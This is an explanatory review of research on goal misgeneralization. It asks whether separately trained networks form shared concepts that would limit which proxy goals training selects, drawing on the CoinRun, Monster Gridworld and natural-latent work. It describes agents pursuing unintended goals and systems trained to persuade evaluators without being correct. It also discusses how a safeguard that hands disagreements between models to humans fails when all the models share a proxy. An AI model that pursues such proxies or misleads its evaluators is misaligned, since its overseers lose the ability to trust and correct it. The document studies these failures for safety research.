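# Whether a shared ontology narrows the proxy goals that training can select

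## What is a proxy goal, and how could shared concepts limit which one an AI learns?

A proxy goal is a goal that an AI system learns in place of the one its designers intended, because both led to the same behaviour throughout training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only later, in some situation that training did not cover. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The agent practised on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere,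 always within reach, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It generally ignored the coin, and picked it up only when it happened to run into it.

The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The problem was that in every training level, an agent pursuing the coin would behave the same way as one trying to reach the end. So Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, and tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. The larger the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, the less often the agent ran to the end without it, and even 2% made a large difference.

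In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and averaged the results over ten seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of its data. As a check, they also made the coin invisible. The agent trained with the coin in a fixed position earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been collecting coins by accident. Training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere.

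### What counts as a goal

In CoinRun, the designers meant the agent to learn to get the coin, which is the intended goal. The proxy goal is to reach the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of such an unintended goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would lack skill, which is far less worrying because a system that has lost its skills can do only limited damage.

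A faulty reward is a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. There the feedback itself favoured the wrong thing. One can tell the two problems apart by the score. A system that exploits a faulty reward scores well on it while doing something nobody wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent, once the coin moves, scores badly on the very reward that trained it. (The word "proxy" can mislead here, because many writers, including those of the safety report, also use it for a flawed reward that designers write down. In the literature on goal misgeneralization it means the goal that the system ends up with.)

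Koch and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. A neural network can therefore have a goal even if it contains no explicit objective. Saying that an agent is trying to reach the end of the level means only that this description predicts its path on levels it has never seen.

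Such a definition risks being empty, since one could describe any behaviour as the pursuit of that behaviour. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on paths through a grid of squares. They calculated how probable each path would be if it came from an agent heading for a particular square, averaged over all possible target squares. They compared this with the path's probability under a "device", a fixed table that pairs each observation with an action. For paths that went reliably to the wrong square, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that they came from an agent, the same as for paths to the right square. For paths that wandered at random until they hit one memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The test therefore separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill, as the definition requires. However, the paths came from hand-written rules, not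 a trained network, and the computation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Why training leaves the choice open

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the CoinRun situation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on it can never count against the proxy. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than a set amount, C.

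Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their (larger) share after deployment, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at some policy within ε of the best average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy at which training could stop pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls short of the best intended reward there by more than β times C. For example, if 2% of CoinRun levels have a misplaced coin, an agent that pursues only the end of the level loses at most 0.02 in average reward, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 could stop at that agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof for the limiting case, where the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation.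 A training process that may return any capable agent with a perfect training record may then return one with the wrong goal.

Both results are about what *can* happen. The CoinRun agents did much better with 2% of the coins moved, even though a 2% loss is easy to tolerate. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly, the proofs leave out inductive bias, which is whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. The CoinRun training data underspecify the goal, meaning that they fit several solutions that behave differently on new levels. Inductive bias and the random seed determine which of these solutions an agent learns. Koch and colleagues suspect that agents learned to run to the end of the level because "keep going right" is such a simple rule for action.

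### The argument from shared concepts

If training data alone cannot settle which goal a network learns, perhaps the stock of ideas available to the network can. Call a property or kind of thing that a network represents internally, and can use in its decisions, a *concept*, and the whole set of concepts in which it represents the world its *ontology*. A network with no concept of a coin could hardly learn to seek coins as such. An argument that starts from this thought makes three separate claims:

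1. Networks trained separately form the same concepts.
2. Goals consist of those concepts, so the candidate set (the proxies that a network can represent and that training has not ruled out) is small, and much the same for every network.
3. Inductive biases rank the candidates alike, so separate training runs choose the same proxy.

The natural abstraction hypothesis supports the first claim. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth states that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it is usually much smaller than a full description of the system, and that these compact summaries are the high-level concepts people use. Under the hypothesis, a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use approximately the same concepts. Theorists have since made the idea more exact with "natural latents". *The Representational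 Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) assembles evidence that models' numerical representations of different languages and kinds of data share a structure, and that the shared part is growing. This work concerns how systems represent the world and does not address what they pursue, so the argument depends on the second and third claims to connect the two.

CoinRun shows how each of them could fail.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes some of the concepts found inside a CoinRun network. The researchers broke down the activity of one of its middle layers during play into sixteen recurring patterns, and looked at which parts of the screen set off each pattern most strongly. One responded to coins. Another responded to long walls that face left, which is how the end of a level looks to a character coming from that side. Others responded to buzzsaws, boxes and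 the edges of platforms. The researchers chose these labels using images in which the coin lay in its usual place, so it is less certain that the "coin" pattern would respond to a coin anywhere else. But it is fair to say that this network represented both the coin, which its designers cared about, and the wall next to it. When the coin is moved, the agent controlled by this network also runs past it.

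Even if every CoinRun network formed exactly these concepts, there might still be many candidate goals. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level" and "go to the end of the level", and mentions "always travel to the right" as another option. One could add "touch the last wall", or "get the coin if it is in view, and otherwise head for the wall". All of these goals earn full reward in training. Sharing a set of concepts does not by itself limit how many goals can be built from them. "Always travel to the right" raises a further difficulty because it is hardly a goal about anything in the game world. Koch and colleagues class it as a proxy in the space of actions, and a network could follow it without using its concept of a coin or a wall.

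Even if every network shared the same short list of concepts, say "coin" and "end of level", one agent could head for the coin while another headed for the end. The two would behave identically on every training level. They would differ in how their concepts drive their actions, and comparing their ontologies would not reveal that difference.

Koch and colleagues found two different proxies inside a single agent. The algorithm they used trains an "actor", which picks the actions, together with a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Both relied on the same visual network, so they used the same features of the game. The critic gave its highest values at the end of the level, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. To find out which goal the actor had learned, the researchers built levels whose end wall the character could walk through. The critic's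 estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. One set of visual features had thus given rise to both "get to the wall" and "keep moving right". This is weaker evidence than two full training runs that end in different proxies, because the actor and the critic have different jobs in training, but it shows that the same concepts need not lead to the same proxy.

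Koch and colleagues used a network without memory, Shah and colleagues used one with memory and a different algorithm, and Hilton and colleagues studied an even smaller one, yet all of them ended up running to the end of the level. The agreement between these separate runs looks quite robust, but a test with a moved coin cannot distinguish "end of the level" from "last wall" or "keep right", and only the test with the walk-through wall did. How often two runs agree depends on how finely one describes the goals, and a coarse enough test will make almost any two agents look alike.

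### What hangs on the answer

Shah and colleagues admit that their account shows only that training can yield either the intended goal or another one, and does not predict which. If the possible proxies were few and known, designers could build training situations that separate the intended goal from each likely proxy, as moving the coin in a few levels did in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on distinguishing levels once someone has identified them, and a short list of proxies would help designers find those levels. Even without such a list, goals may be predictable from an agent's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict them this way, using more than 100 training sequences in mazes of coloured shapes.

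It also matters whether AI systems from different developers would fail together. Shah and colleagues discuss a safeguard in which developers train several models on the same task and hand the decision to a human whenever the models disagree. This works only if the models have learned different goals. If every training run produces the same proxy, the models will agree when they are all wrong, and the decision won't go to a human. Shah and colleagues also worry that in a world full of powerful AI systems, a condition that held throughout training could change, causing a few systems to fail and set off failures in others. If the systems shared a proxy, far more than a few would fail at the first step. But a shared proxy would also mean that a careful study of one model could warn the developers of all the others, which would be valuable if most models never get such a study.

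## Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

Two systems can predict the same events equally well and still describe the world in different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous for scientific theories, and it also arises for neural networks, because training corrects a network's outputs without specifying the terms it uses to reach them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when two such systems must share a concept, but the theorem concerns idealised reasoners. Whether real networks resemble each other has to be measured, and researchers now interpret those measurements quite differently than they did in 2024.

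### Natural latents

Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, model a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ is the positions and velocities of all the molecules in one small region, and X₂ is the same for another small region some distance away. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each explains these probabilities with a latent variable, a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to account for observations. Their latent variables may look nothing alike. Wentworth and Lorell look for a condition under which Alice can be certain that hers is computable from Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses.

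The condition has two parts. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the two regions if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Temperature nearly satisfies this condition. Someone who knows the temperature of the gas can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by observing those in the other, because their motion is chaotic.

A latent variable is *redundant* if each region alone is enough to work it out, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂

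Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature comes close to this too, since measuring either region gives nearly the same, very precise estimate. A *natural latent* is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. Real cases satisfy the two conditions only approximately, so the definitions allow some error. For redundancy, H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty in bits about Λ that remains after seeing one region, must not exceed a small number ε.

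The main theorem concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′, for the same X₁ and X₂. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ′ is something the two regions have in common, because each reveals it by itself. Mediation means that everything they have in common goes through Λ, so Λ must contain enough information to work out Λ′.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority result is almost redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, and most of it comes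 from coins that are very nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within twice that average, about 0.12 bits.

Translation between Alice and Bob follows directly from the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell require each reasoner's latent variable to account for all the dependence between the regions, so Bob's variable must mediate. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so Bob's variable determines it. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂. For Bob's variable to determine Alice's in both cases, hers must be computable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. The theorem also implies that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, as a temperature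 in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit.

These results are strong, but they have several limits. First, a natural latent need not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. Two short reviews of the same film are correlated, but a reader can't work out everything they have in common from just one of them, so no variable can be both mediating and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases usually involve approximate natural latents, and their theorems don't establish how much of the world is like a gas rather than like film reviews.

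The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide them into parts. Two networks that were trained on different data, or that differ in skill, may not meet either condition.

The theorem covers only what information a latent variable contains, which is a more serious gap for the argument about proxy goals. If Bob uses X₁, the full state of one region, as his latent variable, the temperature can be computed from it, but he has no separate variable for temperature. A network in Bob's position would hold the information without having the concept in the sense that matters here, as something it can use in its decisions. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons, but no proof, to expect that systems will often represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it suits a system that must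 pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system whose conclusions must survive the loss of any one input.

Whether two variables count as the same depends on which situations one considers. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far end, so its position and the end wall's position determine each other, and under the theorem they are the same variable. Even a perfect translation between two CoinRun agents would not show whether either tracks the coin or the wall.

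### Do networks place the same things close together?

Wentworth and Lorell believe that convergence is largely the norm in practice. They draw part of their evidence from a paper about real networks, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argued that networks with different designs, data and training tasks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

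A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, or vector. One cannot compare the vectors of two networks number by number, because each network has its own axes. But one can check whether the networks place the same inputs close together. Huh and colleagues did this with mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Take n inputs. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs whose vectors are closest to its own in one network, and N′(i) the k closest in the other. The overlap is

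S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two networks share four of an image's ten neighbours, that image contributes 0.4 to the average. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks in this way. The networks that did well on a standard set of visual tasks were similar to one another, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia, giving the language models the captions, and checking whether pictures with similar vectors had captions with similar vectors. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision networks.

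Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, a representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that serves a few, so fewer representations will work. Second, if there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small ones may each learn a different approximation. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions among those that fit the data, which narrows the options further. They also note that different senses carry different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so systems that rely on different senses may never converge completely.

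#### Correcting the scores

Part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no similarity.

One reason is width, the number of components in a network's vectors. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common score that compares the full tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs in two networks. It depends on how strongly the components of one network's vectors vary together with those of the other's. For two unrelated networks one might expect this to be zero. But with a limited number of inputs, some components will vary together by accident, and the more components there are, the more such accidents add up. For independent, standardised vectors with d and d′ components, the expected total is

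d × d′ / (n − 1)

After scaling, the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, which reached 8 in the comparison of vision and language networks. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends on k instead of d, so width hardly affects it.

The other reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of the two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400. The more pairs they compare, the higher the highest score will be by chance alone.

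The remedy of Gröger and colleagues is to shuffle. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real correspondence, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give the range of scores that luck can produce. Let τ be the threshold that luck exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

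max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A score that luck could explain becomes 0, and perfect similarity remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one network's set of points fits onto the other's after a rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. So the networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They note that they found no evidence for anything stronger, but have not proved it false. *Representation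 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' original work also found only a very weak trend when it used CKA.

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison mixed up two questions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If one survives calibration and the other does not, the cause could be either difference. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. Imagine joining all n inputs into one network of links, using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. This is the minimum spanning tree. The new measure is the share of links that the trees of two networks have in common:

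|T ∩ T′| / (n − 1)

Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, this overlap was always above chance after calibration, and it generally rose with network size. You and colleagues conclude that networks also converge on global structure, provided the comparison considers only which inputs are connected.

This is probably right, though the new measure is less global than it sounds. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of any such tree. That may be one reason the two measures ranked the pairs of networks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

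You and colleagues then made distances count. They multiplied each shared link or neighbour by a weight

w = exp(−|log D − log D′| / t)

where D and D′ are the (rescaled) distances in the two networks and a smaller t is stricter. With t at 1, the local and global scores kept 86% and 83% of their original size. With t at 0.1 they kept 39% and 35%, and with t at 0.01 less than 6%. The fall by itself shows little, because stricter weights must lower any score. At t = 0.1, a difference of 10% between two distances already reduces the weight to 0.39, so the networks may disagree only moderately. The more informative result is that the advantage of larger networks shrank as the weights became stricter. Larger networks agree more about which things are related, and this holds much less for how closely they are related.

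#### Agreement that training did not create

Shuffling removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity that arises because two networks process the same inputs in the same way before they have learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined this in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They also compared untrained models with random weights.

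Training made the models less alike, lowering their average CKA from 0.864 to 0.612. These scores are uncalibrated, so width may inflate them, but neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, where chance would give less than 0.01. Similar sentences produce similar vectors even in a network with random weights, and language models share most of their basic design, so similarity between them need not come from training. Agreement between vision networks given pictures and language networks given captions is better evidence that they learned something in common, because a picture of a dog and the word "dog" share nothing that untrained networks could simply pass along.

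Usama and Chang also found that the similarity between models depends on the layers compared. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that language models converge in how they take in a problem but diverge in how they work out an answer. The size of this gap is uncertain because the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop.

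Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though one might expect the opposite if convergence reflects a correct picture of the world. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas a question about science or common sense allows many routes to the right answer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested separately. It fits Huh and colleagues' argument that tighter constraints leave fewer solutions, but it also implies that when a task allows many solutions, capable networks may well learn different ones.

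In a last experiment, Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict from one model's vectors whether its answer would be right could do the same for another model 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so there was very little shared information to remove. Removing it changed only 1.5% of the answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems, which is therefore weak evidence that the models hardly use what they share.

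### Do individual features recur?

Neighbour overlap describes a whole set of inputs, but the argument about proxies requires particular concepts, such as that of a coin, to appear in many networks. Vision networks provide some direct evidence of this. Huh and colleagues cite 2023 work by Dravid and others on "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of networks. Searching for matching units can show that some exist, but not how much of each network has no match.

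A common way to list a language model's concepts is to train a sparse autoencoder on it. This second, simpler network learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on percent signs, another on adverbs such as "often". If the dictionary lists the model's real concepts, training another autoencoder on the same model should produce the same dictionary.

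In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if it closely matched its partner both in the pattern that activates it and in the activity it writes back. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a dictionary of about 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were interpretable. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar feature.

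The disagreement came from the autoencoders, since both dictionaries in each comparison were for the same language model. The result is therefore not evidence that networks form different concepts, but it does undermine the use of such dictionaries to compare networks. If dictionaries for two separate networks shared 30% of their features, one couldn't tell whether the networks differed, because two dictionaries for a single network overlap by the same amount. The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder and the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older type, for which earlier researchers had reported that over 90% of features recur, and less with larger dictionaries.

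More recent results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing the language model's activity and preserving its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording.

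The unstable features were not just noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders reliably found the small subspace containing a group of those features, but divided it differently with each seed. Two maps of the same field can likewise have grids at different angles and both be correct. If this carries over to separately trained networks, they could share a region of meaning but divide it into different concepts. A count of the concepts from which a goal could be made would then depend partly on how the region was divided.

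### World models

All of these networks classify images or predict text. World models are closer to agents, because they predict how an environment will change in response to an action, and a planner can use the predictions to choose what to do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models with two parts. A ready-made vision network, which stayed fixed, turned each image into a vector, and a second network, the predictor, learned to predict the next vector from earlier vectors and actions. The predictors all had the same design but were paired with different vision networks, and the researchers tested whether they would still grow alike. They used five simulated environments, including a maze, an object-pushing task, and a rope.

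The predictor that planned best overall served as the reference, and the others were scored by their neighbour overlap with it. Among the predictors whose vision networks were transformers, now the most common design, this overlap rose in most environments during the first ten rounds of training. Overlap was usually lower for the predictors after one round than for their vision networks, then often rose with further training. The predictors did not generally become more similar to their own vision networks. The rise therefore did not simply come from the vision networks, and learning the same environment seems to have made the predictors more alike, although the scores did not keep rising steadily up to round 50.

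The predictor that used an older, convolutional vision network, a ResNet, never converged with the others. In the maze it still reached the goal in 76% of attempts, compared with 72 to 74% for the predictors that used the three larger versions of the reference's own vision network, even though its representation was the least similar of all. At least in this simple task, then, a network could be as competent as the others and still organise the situation differently. The ResNet predictor planned worse in the other four environments, which would fit the idea that only capable networks converge.

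Li and colleagues also connected layers of one predictor to layers of another through a small adapter network and trained only the adapter. For several pairs of good predictors, planning with the combined model worked almost as well as with the original predictors. This is stronger evidence than neighbour overlap, since it shows that one network can use what another has computed. But the adapter has to learn the translation, so the result resembles the guarantee for Alice and Bob in that both networks have the information, though not necessarily as the same separate concepts. And since the planning takes place outside the predictor, these experiments test for shared knowledge of an environment and don't show which goals the networks would learn.

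### From shared neighbourhoods to shared concepts

Suppose two networks both represent the shape and colour of objects, but colour affects distances ten times as much in one as in the other. Objects will have different neighbours in the two networks, although the networks have the same two concepts. Two networks may also have nearly all the same neighbours even though only one of them has a faint signal for coins. A signal that hardly affects distances will hardly affect the score, but a goal could still depend on it.

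It can also be unclear what a signal represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to this research. If dogs usually trigger a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light triggers it too, does the state represent dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses? Correlation cannot settle this. On the theories that Landau and Keren favour, the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the state. The "coin" pattern that Hilton and colleagues labelled from ordinary CoinRun levels is ambiguous in the same way, because it could represent a coin, a coin next to a wall, or the end of a level. If a second network had a pattern that responded to the same images, the two patterns could still respond differently once someone moved the coin.

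The claim that separately trained networks form the same concepts supports the argument about proxies only if each network has a coin signal that responds to coins wherever they lie and is available to the part of the network that chooses actions. One could test this by altering the signal in several networks and checking whether their behaviour changes in the same way. Usama and Chang came closest to such a test, using language models, and their shared signal was barely better than guessing. There is much firmer evidence that capable networks share neighbourhoods, which makes common concepts more plausible, but two networks could share neighbourhoods even if only one of them could ever pursue a coin.

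## Do shared concepts leave only a few candidate proxies?

Suppose every capable network forms the same concepts, including "coin" and "wall". A goal would still have to pass two filters to become a candidate. The *expressibility filter* removes any goal that the network's concepts cannot express. The *reward filter* removes any goal that, if pursued, would earn noticeably less reward in training than the intended goal, because training would push the network away from it. Networks with the same concepts and training environment will have the same candidate set, almost by definition, but that set may still be large.

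The number of candidate proxies depends partly on how strictly training selects for reward. Real training stops short of the optimum, so it allows goals that reduce reward slightly as well as those that don't reduce it at all.

### Three concepts, many goals

Monster Gridworld, a simple game that Shah and colleagues designed, shows how much difference this makes. An agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed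 all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists some goals that this agent might have learned. Collecting only apples would fail in training because the monsters would catch the agent, and collecting only shields would earn nothing. But three other goals might all do about equally well:

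- collect both shields and apples
- collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples
- collect exactly five shields, then apples

The last makes some sense, since the game has five monsters and each shield destroys one. The list is the post's untested judgement. If the list is right, the reward filter removed the two simplest goals and left only combinations, which would count against the idea that having few concepts means having few possible goals.

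Even this list is too short, because preferences can vary in strength. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the 25-step training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. The agent ended up somewhere in between. The spectrum contains infinitely many goals, although neighbouring ones lead to nearly the same behaviour.

The training data contained enough information to rule out most of that spectrum, since the agent received points for apples and never for a shield. But over 25 steps, valuing shields too highly lost the agent too few points to matter. Another agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200, and after the monsters were gone it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The longer episodes left fewer candidate proxies, even though they contained the same kinds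 of things to form concepts of.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), an essay that accompanies a fictional scenario about advanced AI, describes another example, in which a small network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right area. The network learned something like "go to the top right corner region and, once there, go to the cheese". Kokotajlo points out that "get the cheese" would have worked just as well in training, and so would "get the cheese if it is in the top right corner, and otherwise avoid it". The learned goal takes more words to describe than the intended one, so a goal's length in English is a poor guide to how easily a network will learn it.

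### Counting the combinations

The number of candidate goals grows quickly when goals can combine concepts. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 10,000 concepts and that one in 1,000 of them would make a goal that fits training. That leaves only ten single-concept goals. Goals of the form "pursue A while B holds" can use any of 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, ordered pairs of concepts. If one in 1,000 of these pairs also fits training, 100,000 two-concept goals remain.

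The natural response is that networks favour simple solutions, so the pairs should count for less. One common way to model this is to give each goal a weight of 2 to the minus b, where b is the number of bits needed to describe it. Picking out one concept from 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. A single-concept goal therefore has a weight of 1/10,000 and a pair has a weight of 1/100,000,000. The surviving goals of each kind have these total weights:

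Singles: 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001

Pairs: 100,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.001

Pairs have the same total weight as single concepts, because each pair has 1/10,000 of the weight but there are 10,000 times as many. Goals made of three or four concepts also total 0.001. Naming another concept reduces each goal's weight by the same factor as it increases the number of possible goals, so long goals never become negligible as a group.

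For the list to be short in practice, combining concepts must carry a further cost. Suppose each concept after the first adds c bits on top of its name. Goals with n concepts then have a total weight of

0.001 × 2^(−c(n − 1))

and single-concept goals hold a share of 1 − 2^(−c) of all the weight. If c is 1 bit, they hold half. If it is 3 bits they hold 87.5%, and if it is only 0.1 they hold about 7%. So the claim that shared concepts leave few candidates depends heavily on a quantity that has nothing to do with whether networks share concepts.

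There are reasons to expect that combining concepts adds some further difficulty. A network that pursues A only while B holds has to detect both and connect them, so that B switches the pursuit of A on and off. The forum post on Monster Gridworld offers the untested guess that a more complex goal fixes more of the network's parameters, leaving fewer settings that would produce it. However, the maze network learned a conditional goal when an unconditional one would have worked, so combining concepts can't have been prohibitively difficult, at least in that network.

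Assuming that pairs fit training no more often than single concepts do was also generous, because any goal that fits will still fit when combined with a condition that was true throughout training. Shah and colleagues give examples of such conditions, including the absence of a major world war and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 concepts describe such conditions, then one in ten of the pairs built on a goal that fits will also fit, instead of one in 1,000.

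Most of these extra goals are harmless duplicates. An assistant that schedules meetings well "while no world war is under way" behaves like one that schedules meetings well, unless a world war starts. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user, Alice, because she liked to meet her friends there. When the pandemic comes and she prefers video calls, it keeps booking restaurants. They would like researchers to estimate what fraction of the conditions that stayed fixed during training cause goal misgeneralization when varied. That estimate would be a much better guide to the number of dangerous candidates than a count of concepts.

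### What a shared language adds

A shared ontology helps even if the list is long, because it fixes the language in which one measures simplicity. Suppose one network has a single concept for "end of the level", while another has to build it from "wall", "faces left" and "last". With the numbers above, the goal of reaching the end takes 13.3 bits to specify in the first network and about 40 in the second. If both have a single concept for "coin", the first network gives the two goals equal weight, while the second gives the coin 100 million times more weight than the end of the level. Two networks like these could train on the same levels, with an equally strong bias towards simplicity, and still learn different goals.

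If the two networks share their basic concepts, the same goals will be simple for both. Training can then select the same proxy in both networks even from a long list, provided that it ranks the candidates the same way in each and one comes out clearly ahead. The argument about proxies can therefore hold even if its claim that the list is short is false, but it then depends much more on how training ranks the candidates.

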